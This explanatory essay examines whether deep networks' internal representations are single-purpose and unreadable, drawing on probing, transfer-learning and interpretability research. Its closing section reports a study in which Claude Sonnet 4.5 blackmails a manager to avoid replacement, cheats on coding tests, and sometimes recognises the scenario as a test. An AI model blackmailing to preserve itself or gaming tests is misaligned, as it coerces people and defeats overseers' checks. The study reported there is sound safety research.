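# Whether the Internal Representations of Deep Networks Are Single-Purpose and Unreadable to Outsiders

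## What a representation is, and the two claims about it

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The layers produce long lists of intermediate numbers, and researchers call the patterns in these lists internal representations. Critics of deep learning have long claimed that these representations serve only the task for which the network learned them, and that people cannot understand them. These claims often appear together, but they are separate and need different evidence. Whether the first is true determines how much of a network's training other projects can reuse, while the second affects how far anyone can check a network's workings other than by watching its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the research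 field that studies how to read representations.

### How a deep network computes

The basic unit of a deep network is the neuron, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 1 and −0.5, the sum and the output are both 0.5. With weights 1 and −1, the sum is −1 and the output is 0. This output is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) describes a plain design in which every neuron receives all the activations of the layer before it. A layer's activations, listed in order, form its activation vector. A layer of 512 neurons gives a vector of 512 numbers, or a point in 512-dimensional space.

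A network's weights are set by training rather than by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains that a language model's training starts from random values. The model predicts the next word of a text, and a separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct answer slightly more likely. This cycle repeats trillions of times. Training scores only the final prediction, so nothing in the procedure requires the intermediate numbers to match any category that people use. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations change with every input.

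Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

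The attention part moves information from one token's position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is an ordinary block of neurons that works on each position separately. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues inferred that one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights that read and write it to match, without changing the model's behavior. So we have no special reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to have a meaning of its own.

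Meaning can still lie along a direction, which is a particular mixture of coordinates. Suppose that a vector has only two numbers and that a network marks French text along the direction (1, 1). To read this direction, one takes the dot product by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A first text gives the activation vector (3, 1), and the dot product is 3 + 1 = 4. A second gives (3, −3) and a third (−1, 1), and for both the dot product is 0. Only the first text is French. Neither number alone could have shown this, because the second text has the same first number and the third text has the same second number. One can also write along the direction, which researchers call steering. Adding (2, 2) to the second text's vector gives (5, −1), whose dot product is 4, so any later layer that reads this direction will now treat the text as French.

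Real models have thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), one of many works that build on it, treats an activation vector as a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all of them are. Finding one successful direction therefore supports only the weak form.

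A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents. Many researchers also use the word for the direction that represents it. A philosopher's post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, separates the two uses with a distinction from the study of minds. The vehicle is the activity inside the network that stands for something, and the content is what it stands for, such as dog heads.

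### Carrying information and putting it to use

A person's heart rate rises with excitement, so it carries information about excitement, but few people would say that it represents excitement in the way a map represents a town. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give this example to show that carrying information is a weak criterion for representation. Every activation in a network depends on the input and so carries some information about it. Stricter criteria also require that the information be in a format the rest of the system could use, or that the system actually use it.

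A working definition of a representation that suits both complaints is a pattern of activity inside a network that carries information about the input and that later computation can use. The best evidence that later computation can use a pattern is that it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, follow the philosopher Harding in adding that the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so that inserting it in the wrong place makes the model mistake one thing for another. Harding also ties each representation to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes the notion much less general. The objection is strong here because, if a representation exists only relative to a task, the complaint that representations serve one task is nearly true by definition.

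### What a probe shows and what an intervention shows

To find out whether a layer carries information about some property, researchers usually train a probe. They run a few thousand inputs labeled with that property through the network, record the layer's activations, fit a small classifier to most of the data and test it on the rest. The classifier must be simple, often just a dot product and a threshold, because a powerful one could compute the property from almost any trace of the input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives this as the reason for restricting probes to simple functions.

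A probe's success does not show that the network needs the information the probe found. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of other sentences with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, and did about as well on networks trained on sentences of mixed tense. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy dropped to between 60 and 63 per cent.

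An intervention changes an activation while the network runs to test whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and interventions on a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. They copied the activations at one shape's position from a run on a two-shape image into a run on a one-shape image. In the middle layers this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the count poorly from such positions. In the final layers the probes exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, but copying activations at the same positions did not change the answer. The study shows that probe and intervention results can differ in both directions, but it cannot show how common such mismatches are because the network is small and the images are artificial.

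In language, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) reports a similar contrast. Interventions were far more selective than probes, picking out only a few places where a piece of information affected the output. But an intervention with no effect is weaker evidence than it seems, because other components can partly make up for one that a researcher has switched off, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

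### The two claims and their independence

The single-purpose claim is that a representation is useful only for the task on which the network learned it, and so is not reusable. Another task, or another part of the same model, would have to learn its own representation from scratch. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports the argument behind this claim, which is that deep networks' representations lack structure and that this is partly why learning transfers badly between tasks.

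The unreadability claim is that an outside observer cannot both say in words what a representation is about and confirm that description with a test. In the popular version, which Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* puts well, we can know everything about what networks are doing and "discern very little about how or why".

Either claim can be true of a representation while the other is false. Some early layers of image networks respond to edges, which a person can name and almost any visual task can use, so both claims are false of those layers. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello to continue them legally. Probes recovered the state of the board from its activations, and when the researchers altered the activations to fit a different board, the predicted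 moves could follow the altered board. This representation is readable, but it has no obvious use outside Othello.

In theory, a representation can also be reusable but unreadable. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow for "machine-specific" concepts, which a network uses repeatedly in different contexts but which people have no way to describe. An engineer who builds a new system on an old network's activations can benefit from such concepts without knowing what any of them means because, as Baker and colleagues note, transfer requires only the right information in a usable format. Their comparison with an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for whoever has the key, illustrates a case where both claims hold. If one layer encoded information in a way that only one later layer could decode, and only for one task,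 no outsider could use or read the pattern.

Having a single purpose is different from having a single meaning. A single-purpose representation has only one use and is hard to adapt to others. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one kind of thing, such as the colour blue. This makes it easy to read, and it may still serve many tasks. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers commonly attribute this to superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. A polysemantic neuron is hard to read on its own, however many tasks it serves.

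### Four grades of reading

"Readable" covers several achievements, and Hu and colleagues' account of how interpretability researchers should draw inferences suggests a way to divide them. An observer may be able to:

1. detect a property, by finding activity that tracks it;
2. name it, with a description that also holds for new inputs;
3. show that it affects the output, by changing the activity and getting the change that the description predicts;
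4. explain how the network computes it and what later parts do with it.

Othello-GPT shows that researchers can detect a representation before they know the right way to describe it. In 2022, probes with a hidden layer could identify black, white and empty squares, but linear probes did poorly. Later researchers asked whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.5 per cent accuracy by the sixth of eight layers. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) tested the new description by adding the matching direction to the residual stream, to change a square from "yours" to "mine". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats the success of such interventions as evidence that the probes had found what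 the model uses to track the board.

Detection also favours simple features. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation biases* that networks may represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones, so the features that are easiest to find need not be the ones that contribute most to the network's computation.

The grades do not follow a strict order. Neuroscientists have known for decades that the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, drives the capture of prey, but Baker and colleagues note that researchers still dispute what its activity represents. The middle layers in Huang and Chang's study are similar. The intervention changed the count, but it is uncertain exactly what those positions carry.

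Explanation is the hardest, because several different accounts of what a component does can fit the same intervention. Barez and colleagues add that an identified pathway may be one of several working together. In their example, researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not establish that the model represents refusal only through that direction. People may agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it is readable, because some accept a probe as enough and others require a full explanation.

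### Unreadable in principle, or unread so far

The claim that nobody could read a network's representations is much stronger than the claim that nobody has. Duede, drawing on the philosophers Humphreys and Creel, makes the stronger claim that it is impossible to identify the high-level rules by which a deep network turns inputs into outputs. He concludes only that this opacity prevents a direct check on whether the parts of a network stand for parts of the world, not that they fail to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new data. They call it a conjecture and argue that the whole field depends on it. Barez and colleagues also regard the present limits as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. Nobody has proved either position. The history of Othello-GPT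 is a reason for caution about the pessimistic one, since an observer with only linear probes and the wrong pair of labels could easily have concluded that the network's representation of the board was unreadable.

Whether a representation is readable also depends on who is looking. A member of the public using a chatbot sees only its replies and cannot record or change its activations. A researcher with the weights can, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, measure every number exactly, repeat every run and intervene at any point, which is better access than almost any natural scientist has. But researchers still have few ways to get from the numbers to a description. Probes find only properties that somebody has thought to look for and can label. Other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, identify candidate features without needing labels, but they build in assumptions about what a feature is.

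Observers also differ in how precise a reading they need. An engineer who wants to steer a model's tone can work with a rough description of one direction, but that description could be almost useless to an inspector who must guarantee that the model will never behave in a certain way.

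## Whether features learned for one task serve another

The argument for single-purpose representations assumes that training removes whatever it does not reward, and that whatever helps with one task is useless for another. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found each only partly true. Training does score only the final output, so it never rewards a network for keeping information that the task does not need. If both assumptions also held, a network trained to tell cats from dogs would end up with activations that separate cats from dogs and carry little else.

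Most of the evidence comes from transfer learning, in which engineers train a network on one task and reuse part of it for a second. They can freeze the copied layers and train only newly added ones, or fine-tune the copied layers, so their weights also change during training on the second task. Freezing is the stricter test of whether a representation is reusable, because the new layers must use the old activations as they are. Neither method tests whether parts of one running model share features.

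### What training keeps and what it suppresses

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested the first premise with artificial images of objects whose shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify the objects by one of these properties, then trained linear probes on the upper layers to recover all three. Training a network to classify one property made that property easier to recover, unless the probes could already recover it perfectly before training. The other two properties became harder to recover, but the probes still did better than chance (14.3 per cent accuracy).

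The comparison with untrained networks is important because random weights preserve much of the information in the input. In a second set of images, small copies of one letter formed the outline of a different, larger letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each letter more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing. So a trained network need not have learned the irrelevant information it contains. Much of it may be information from the input that training did not remove.

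Training can also suppress information that a later task might need. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, the networks represented colour much more strongly, and shape became harder to recover from some layers than it had been before training.

A second task can use information left in the first network's features even if that network never used it. But above-chance accuracy on the second task does not show that this information is good enough to do the task well.

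### Copying layers from one network to another

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured this one layer at a time. They used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs labeled with 1,000 classes, and split the classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each. The experiment then had four steps:

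1. Train one eight-layer network on A and another on B.
2. Copy the first *n* layers of the A network into a new network, freeze them, and give the remaining layers random weights.
3. Train the remaining layers on B, and compare the result with the network that learned B from the start.
4. As a control, repeat steps 2 and 3 with layers copied from the B network, so that the old task and the new one are the same.

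They did this for every *n* from 1 to 7, on four random splits. The networks trained in the ordinary way classified 62.5 per cent of new images correctly.

The control used features from a network trained on B itself, and it still lost accuracy when the cut fell in the middle of the network. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this loss to broken co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers learn together, and each adjusts to the particular outputs of the other. When one of them is frozen and the next starts again from random weights, training does not find the same arrangement again. When features are transferred from A to B, only the loss beyond that of the control is due to specificity, meaning that the features suit A better than B.

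| Layers copied and frozen | Loss on the same task (control) | Loss on the other half of ImageNet | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None | Almost none | None needed |
| 3 | Small | Slight | Broken co-adaptation |
| 4 or 5 | Largest | Clear | Broken co-adaptation |
| 6 or 7 | Very small | Clear, about 8 percentage points at layer 7 | Specificity |

The early layers were therefore general and the late ones more specific, but freezing even seven of the eight layers lowered accuracy by only about 8 points. The loss depended heavily on how similar the two tasks were. When Yosinski and colleagues put 551 classes of man-made things in one half and 449 classes of natural things in the other, the loss rose to 25 points. Even these features worked much better than random weights, since networks whose first three or more layers had frozen random weights performed close to chance.

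These figures depend on the pair of tasks as much as on the layer, because generality here means usefulness for one particular second task. They also come from few runs, since each network took nine and a half days to train.

### The same pattern in networks that solve equations

The pattern might be peculiar to photographs, where edges and patches of colour turn up everywhere. In *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018) looked for it in networks that took a position in a square as input and learned to output the electric potential there. A small concentrated charge inside the square produced the potential, and the tasks differed only in the charge's location.

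They repeated the copying experiment, moving layers from a network trained on a charge at the centre to a task whose charge lay 60 per cent of the way to one edge. They divided the error after this move by the error of the same-task control, so a perfectly general layer would score 1. The first two of the four hidden layers scored about 5, which was within the variation between runs. The third scored 64 when each layer had 8 neurons and 18 when each had 16. The fourth scored about 100,000.

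The first layer was readable as well as reusable. Magill and colleagues found nine main components in its activations, which they could describe as coordinates. Two gave the position in the square, slightly rotated, and the others together picked out the four corners, the four walls and the centre. Such coordinates are understandably useful wherever the charge is. But this family of tasks is very narrow, and the experiment does not show that the layer would help with a different equation. The result for the fourth layer is more surprising, because moving a single charge made its features nearly useless.

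### Why some training produces more reusable features

Whether features learned for one task serve another depends heavily on how many tasks the network learns. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, used artificial stimuli that varied in five hidden properties, much as berries vary in colour and shape. The networks received a scrambled version of these properties and learned to answer yes-or-no questions, each depending on a different weighted mixture of the five.

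After training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the last layer before the output to answer a new question. They fitted it on stimuli from one half of the range and tested it on the other half. This works only if the layer represents each property in the same way across the whole range, which they call an abstract representation. When a network had learned to answer one or two questions, the classifier did poorly even on the half used to fit it. Accuracy on the other half passed 90 per cent when the network had learned to answer eight. A stricter test, in which the exact value of a property had to be predicted, required nine questions.

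The reason is visible in the error that training reduces. In a simplified version of the network, the error for one stimulus is

error = ½ × the sum, over all questions, of (sign(A**x**) − W**r**(**x**))²

Here **x** is the list of hidden properties, each row of A defines one question, sign(A**x**) is the list of correct answers, **r**(**x**) is the layer's activation vector, and W holds the output weights. The error is small only if the correct answers can be read from **r**(**x**) with a dot product. With P questions about D properties, the answers vary along roughly min(P, D) dimensions. One question therefore requires only one dimension, and the rest of the representation can collapse, while eight questions about five properties require all five dimensions.

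Training rewards only what lowers the error, but that does not by itself favour single-purpose representations. With enough related tasks, a reusable representation lowers the error. The tasks do have to be related. When Johnston and Fusi randomly assigned yes or no to blocks of stimuli, no abstract representation of the five properties formed. But when they trained networks on 15 structured questions together with more than 45 random ones, the representation remained strongly abstract. The effect of related tasks may help explain the ImageNet results, because sorting photographs into 500 classes resembles answering many related questions about the same images, but this extrapolates from small networks with artificial inputs.

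The way training scores answers also matters. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained the same design of network on ImageNet with nine different loss functions, the formulas that turn a prediction into an error. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer for eight other sets of images. One of these, Stanford Cars, asks for the model of a car. Three of the nine show the range:

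| Loss function | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Accuracy on cars, frozen features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy (the standard choice) | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 |

Class separation is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between all images. It approaches 1 as each class shrinks towards a single point. High separation helps with the original classes, but it removes differences within a class that another task may need. If the network represents all sports cars alike, a new classifier cannot tell one car model from another.

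This is good evidence for the single-purpose claim, at least for the end of a network. A gain of less than one point in ImageNet accuracy came with a loss of more than 20 points on cars. But Kornblith and colleagues found consistent differences between networks trained with different loss functions only in about the last third of the layers, and the earlier layers were very similar. Pet breeds were an exception, since slightly greater class separation helped there, and 25 of the 37 breeds in that test are also ImageNet classes.

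### Shared features or a better starting point

Transfer might also succeed for reasons that have little to do with shared features. A trained network's weights may be a good starting point for further training, or they may suit something as basic as the usual distribution of pixel values. This objection applies especially to fine-tuning, because the copied features can change completely before anyone measures the result. In the 2014 experiment, networks with fine-tuned copied layers beat those trained only on the second task by an average of 1.6 points. A better starting point could explain this gain, but longer training cannot, because the same-task control showed no such gain.

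Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tried to separate these explanations. They fine-tuned ImageNet networks on photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays, and compared them with networks that started from random weights. They then cut the new tasks' images into blocks and shuffled them. Shuffling destroys shapes and objects but leaves pixel values unchanged, so smaller blocks leave fewer visual features to reuse.

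The trained weights helped most with ordinary photographs. For photographs and clip art, the advantage shrank as the blocks got smaller, as we would expect if shared features were responsible, but it did not shrink this way for sketches. Networks with trained weights also learned faster on every kind of image, even when the researchers had shuffled individual pixels, which left no shapes intact. So the objection is partly right. Shared features account for some of the benefit, and low-level statistics account for some of the rest, particularly the speed of learning.

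Fine-tuning can change later layers much more than early ones. For the chest X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues compared the activations of fine-tuned networks with those of the original, on a scale where identical activations score 1. The similarity was 0.62 at the first layer and 0.05 in the last block of layers. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) describes a similar pattern in individual channels of a network trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on photographs of celebrities. Some detectors of facial features in the middle layers developed directly from ImageNet detectors, while those in the higher layers appeared to be mostly new.

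*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018), a larger comparison, found evidence for both sides. It tested 16 network designs on 12 other image datasets. Designs that did better on ImageNet also did better on these, with a correlation of 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 after fine-tuning. The correlation was still 0.55 when the networks were trained from random weights, so part of it comes from the designs rather than from anything learned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning beat training from random weights in 189 of 192 cases, but sometimes by very little. With ImageNet training, the best network reached 93.3 per cent accuracy on cars and 89.0 per cent on aircraft, compared with 92.7 and 88.8 per cent without it.

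The objection is much weaker for frozen layers. Their weights never change, so they cannot merely be a good starting point for learning, and deep stacks of frozen random weights were almost useless in the 2014 experiment. Results with frozen networks are therefore the most relevant evidence from newer models.

### Frozen vision models in 2025 and 2026

The networks in these experiments are now old and small. Much of computer vision today relies on foundation models, which a developer trains once on a very large and varied dataset so that others can reuse them. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Meta with 6.7 billion weights. The network learned without labels, by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same image and filling in the representation of hidden patches. The researchers then froze it and trained only new output layers for each task.

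On COCO, a test of drawing boxes around objects, the frozen model scored 66.1 out of 100. The best rival scored 66.0, but its developers trained about 2 billion weights for the task, compared with 100 million for the frozen model. On ADE20k, which requires a label for every pixel, the frozen model scored 63.0, equal to the best earlier system, whose developers had adjusted the whole network. In estimating depth from single photographs of indoor scenes, its average relative error was 4.3 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent for Depth Anything V2, a specialised system with a fine-tuned network.

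The results are partly due to the added layers, which had 927 million weights for ADE20k. But a single linear layer on top of the features still scored 55.9 on that test, so the features already contained much of the information in an easily readable form.

The late layers of this model are also less specific than those of 2014. Siméoni and colleagues tested the features at each of its 40 layers. Image classification and pixel labeling kept improving up to the last layer. Depth estimation and object tracking in video peaked around layer 32, but the last layer was only slightly worse. A plausible reason is that the training had no fixed set of classes for the last layers to specialise in.

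Other researchers have kept building on the model. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) reports that DINOv3 already estimates relative depth better than the Depth Anything series, and that a small module for recombining its features reduces the errors further. Many systems of this kind also fine-tune the network, which makes them weaker evidence about the features.

Training without labels did not automatically produce reusable features. The model kept getting better at classifying whole images throughout training, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at labeling pixels and eventually fell below its earlier level. The researchers fixed this by adding a term to the error that kept the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. Without that term, more training on the original goal made the features less useful for some other tasks, much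 as the better loss functions did on ImageNet.

The features still fall short on some tasks. On street signs, the frozen DINOv3 model reached 87.5 per cent accuracy, while a model trained on captioned images reached 94.8. On one collection of logos, the figures were 86.0 and 93.2. Both tasks depend on recognising written characters, and DINOv3 was trained on images without accompanying text.

Results on satellite images were more mixed. The researchers trained a second model in the same way on 493 million satellite images and compared it with the one trained on pictures from the web. The web model was slightly better on average at classifying satellite images (81.6 per cent against 81.1) and at labeling their pixels, but the satellite model was better at estimating tree height in France, with an average error of 2.02 metres against 2.17.

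Not all of these tasks were completely new to the model. The researchers chose some of its training images for their resemblance to standard test collections, and they included ImageNet itself. They also designed the training with such tests in mind. DINOv3 therefore shows that a network can have highly reusable features when its developers aim for them, but not that networks acquire such features whatever the goal.

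Two smaller networks of the same design illustrate the difference. One had learned from ImageNet labels, and the other had learned to imitate the large DINOv3 model. The first was slightly better at classifying ImageNet photographs (89.6 per cent against 88.9), but the second scored higher on ADE20k (47.8 against 33.3). The second also benefited indirectly from far more images, so the training goal may not account for the whole gap.

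## One feature used across languages, tasks and situations

Transfer experiments do not show whether one model uses the same feature in several of its own tasks. A language model translates, adds and writes code with a single set of weights, but it could still have separate features for each task. Its representations would then be single-purpose.

A direction or component is reused within a model if it is active in different tasks and changing it has a matching effect in each. As with probes, activity alone does not show that the model uses it, or that it does the same thing in each task. Intervening on it can test both. For example, if a direction represents "opposite" in both English and French, replacing it with one for "same meaning" should make the model produce a synonym instead of an antonym in both languages.

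A matching effect can still have a trivial explanation, since two tasks might share only an output format or a common word. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), researchers selected attention heads, the units that make up a transformer's attention layers, using symbolic problems. These heads also influenced a model's answers to problems in ordinary language. But both kinds of problem had yes-or-no answers, so the heads may affect only the final choice between "yes" and "no".

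### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using 30 million features, and traced which of these features influenced the answer. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential in all three. Counting active features would therefore have overstated how much the three computations shared.

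The researchers then intervened on three parts of the computation separately:

1. They replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
2. They replaced the features for small size with features for heat, also from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
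3. They replaced the features that track the language of the prompt. The model gave the same answer in a different language.

A shared word cannot explain these results, because the prompts have no words in common and the correct answers differ. A shared output format cannot explain them either, because the format does not determine whether the answer is a synonym or an antonym. However, the first swap used six times the features' normal activation, and it began to work only at about four times. The swap therefore shows what later layers can do with the English features under conditions that would not arise in ordinary use.

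The shared features could also be English features that the model translates into and out of. Lindsey and colleagues found some support for this, since the multilingual features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its equivalents, as if English were the default output. But in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found the same shared structure in models trained without any English. Shared features therefore don't have to be built around English, even if Claude's partly are.

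The antonym prompts were selected from the successful cases, and the tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. For a broader measure, they ran paragraphs on many topics through the model, along with French and Chinese translations, and divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. Most features in the first and last layers were specific to one language, but the overlap was much higher in the middle layers. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

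This measure could be misleading if many of the shared features respond to something trivial, such as position in the text. Researchers grew more concerned about this when they noticed that longer samples overlapped more. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. Last sentences overlapped more with their translations than first sentences did, while unrelated last sentences overlapped less than unrelated first ones. If trivial features were responsible, position should have made little difference in either case. The model more likely builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text.

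Features can also be reused across tasks. For the sum 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

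This feature's counterpart for 4 + 5 suggests that the feature does more than make the model produce a number ending in 5. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the traced connections ran from the features for 4 + 5 to the multiplication that gives 27, so the model apparently used the 9 as an intermediate result. The researchers inferred this from the traced connections, which are weaker evidence than the intervention on the citation.

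### Circuit components shared between tasks

Before such features were available, researchers looked for reuse between tasks by comparing circuits. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) addresses the criticism that every circuit explains only one task. It studies GPT2-Medium, an early language model, on two tasks. In the names task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert are at school and that Robert gives a ring to somebody, and it must supply "Matthew". In the colours task, the model reads a list of three coloured objects and must give the colour of one.

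The researchers found the important heads by replacing each head's output with its output on a different input and measuring the effect on the answer. Of the 32 heads that mattered most in either task, 25 (78 per cent) mattered in both. Three of the exceptions were "inhibition heads", which make later heads ignore the repeated name in the names task. They were also active in the colours task, but their signal applied to all the colours equally, and replacing their output slightly improved the model's preference for the right answer.

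GPT2-Medium answered only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads, and a fourth head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, but this is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had identified the wrong colours for the model. It is more telling that the heads that copy the answer then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names.

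These two tasks share the operation of choosing one of several words in the prompt and copying it. The deflationary reading is largely right here, since nothing in the experiment points to a common concept. But the operation is still reusable, because it works for both names and colours.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) challenged the use of overlap as evidence. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using the most important tenth of the attention heads and MLP blocks for each input. Even unrelated tasks, such as addition and science exam questions, had largely the same circuits. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance only 0.7 percentage points less than removing the task's own. In one model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which contain thousands of neurons each. Every task may need these blocks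 without using them in the same way. When Li and Subramani built the circuits from single neurons instead, the 0.7-point difference grew to 29.4 points.

This makes the 78 per cent hard to interpret, but it does not undermine the intervention on the inhibition heads, which tested what those heads do. Different circuits also do not always share heads. Merullo and colleagues point out that a known circuit for comparing numbers in a smaller version of the model shares essentially no heads with the circuit for names.

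*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies attention heads whose output, converted into words, describes the task. When a prompt asks for the capital of Japan, one such head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces "cities". Across 17 tasks, an average of 73 per cent of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or only examples, such as "Korea: Seoul".

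To test whether the heads also served the same function, the researchers recorded their average output on one kind of prompt and inserted it into a prompt that gave no task, only "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the recording came from instructions or from examples. Recordings from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect. The examples never mention cities, so the heads were not just repeating a word from the prompt.

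However, the head that produces "cities" in this task produces "companies" when the prompt asks who makes a product, so different tasks use the same head for different content. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes a similar mixture of shared and specialized heads. Different relations between words involve different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly include a common group, along with heads that serve one family of relations or only one relation.

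### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for a model's use of the same concept in very different situations. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. To find one direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text.

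The instructions for the stories prohibited the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, to reduce the chance that the direction only detects a shared word. Another test used prompts with almost identical wording, in which a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller and asks for more. In the later layers, the direction for "terrified" was much more active at the higher, dangerous dose, although nobody in the prompt expresses fear.

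The researchers then steered the model in several kinds of task. In one, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers converted its choices into ratings like those of chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In another, the model played an email assistant that learns that it will soon be replaced and that the manager responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. A third asked for code that had to pass tests the model could pass only by cheating. The table gives the results for the blackmail scenario and one of the coding tasks, with steering at 5 per cent of the typical length of the activation vector.

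| Steering | Blackmail (% of runs) | Cheating on the coding task (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 | 100 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 | 0 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 | 100 |

These three tasks differ widely in format, with one ending in a choice between A and B, another in an email and the third in code. Subtracting a direction is especially informative, because adding one shows only that it can cause a behavior, while subtracting "desperate" prevented blackmail that would otherwise have occurred. The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model because the released version too often identified the scenario as a test.

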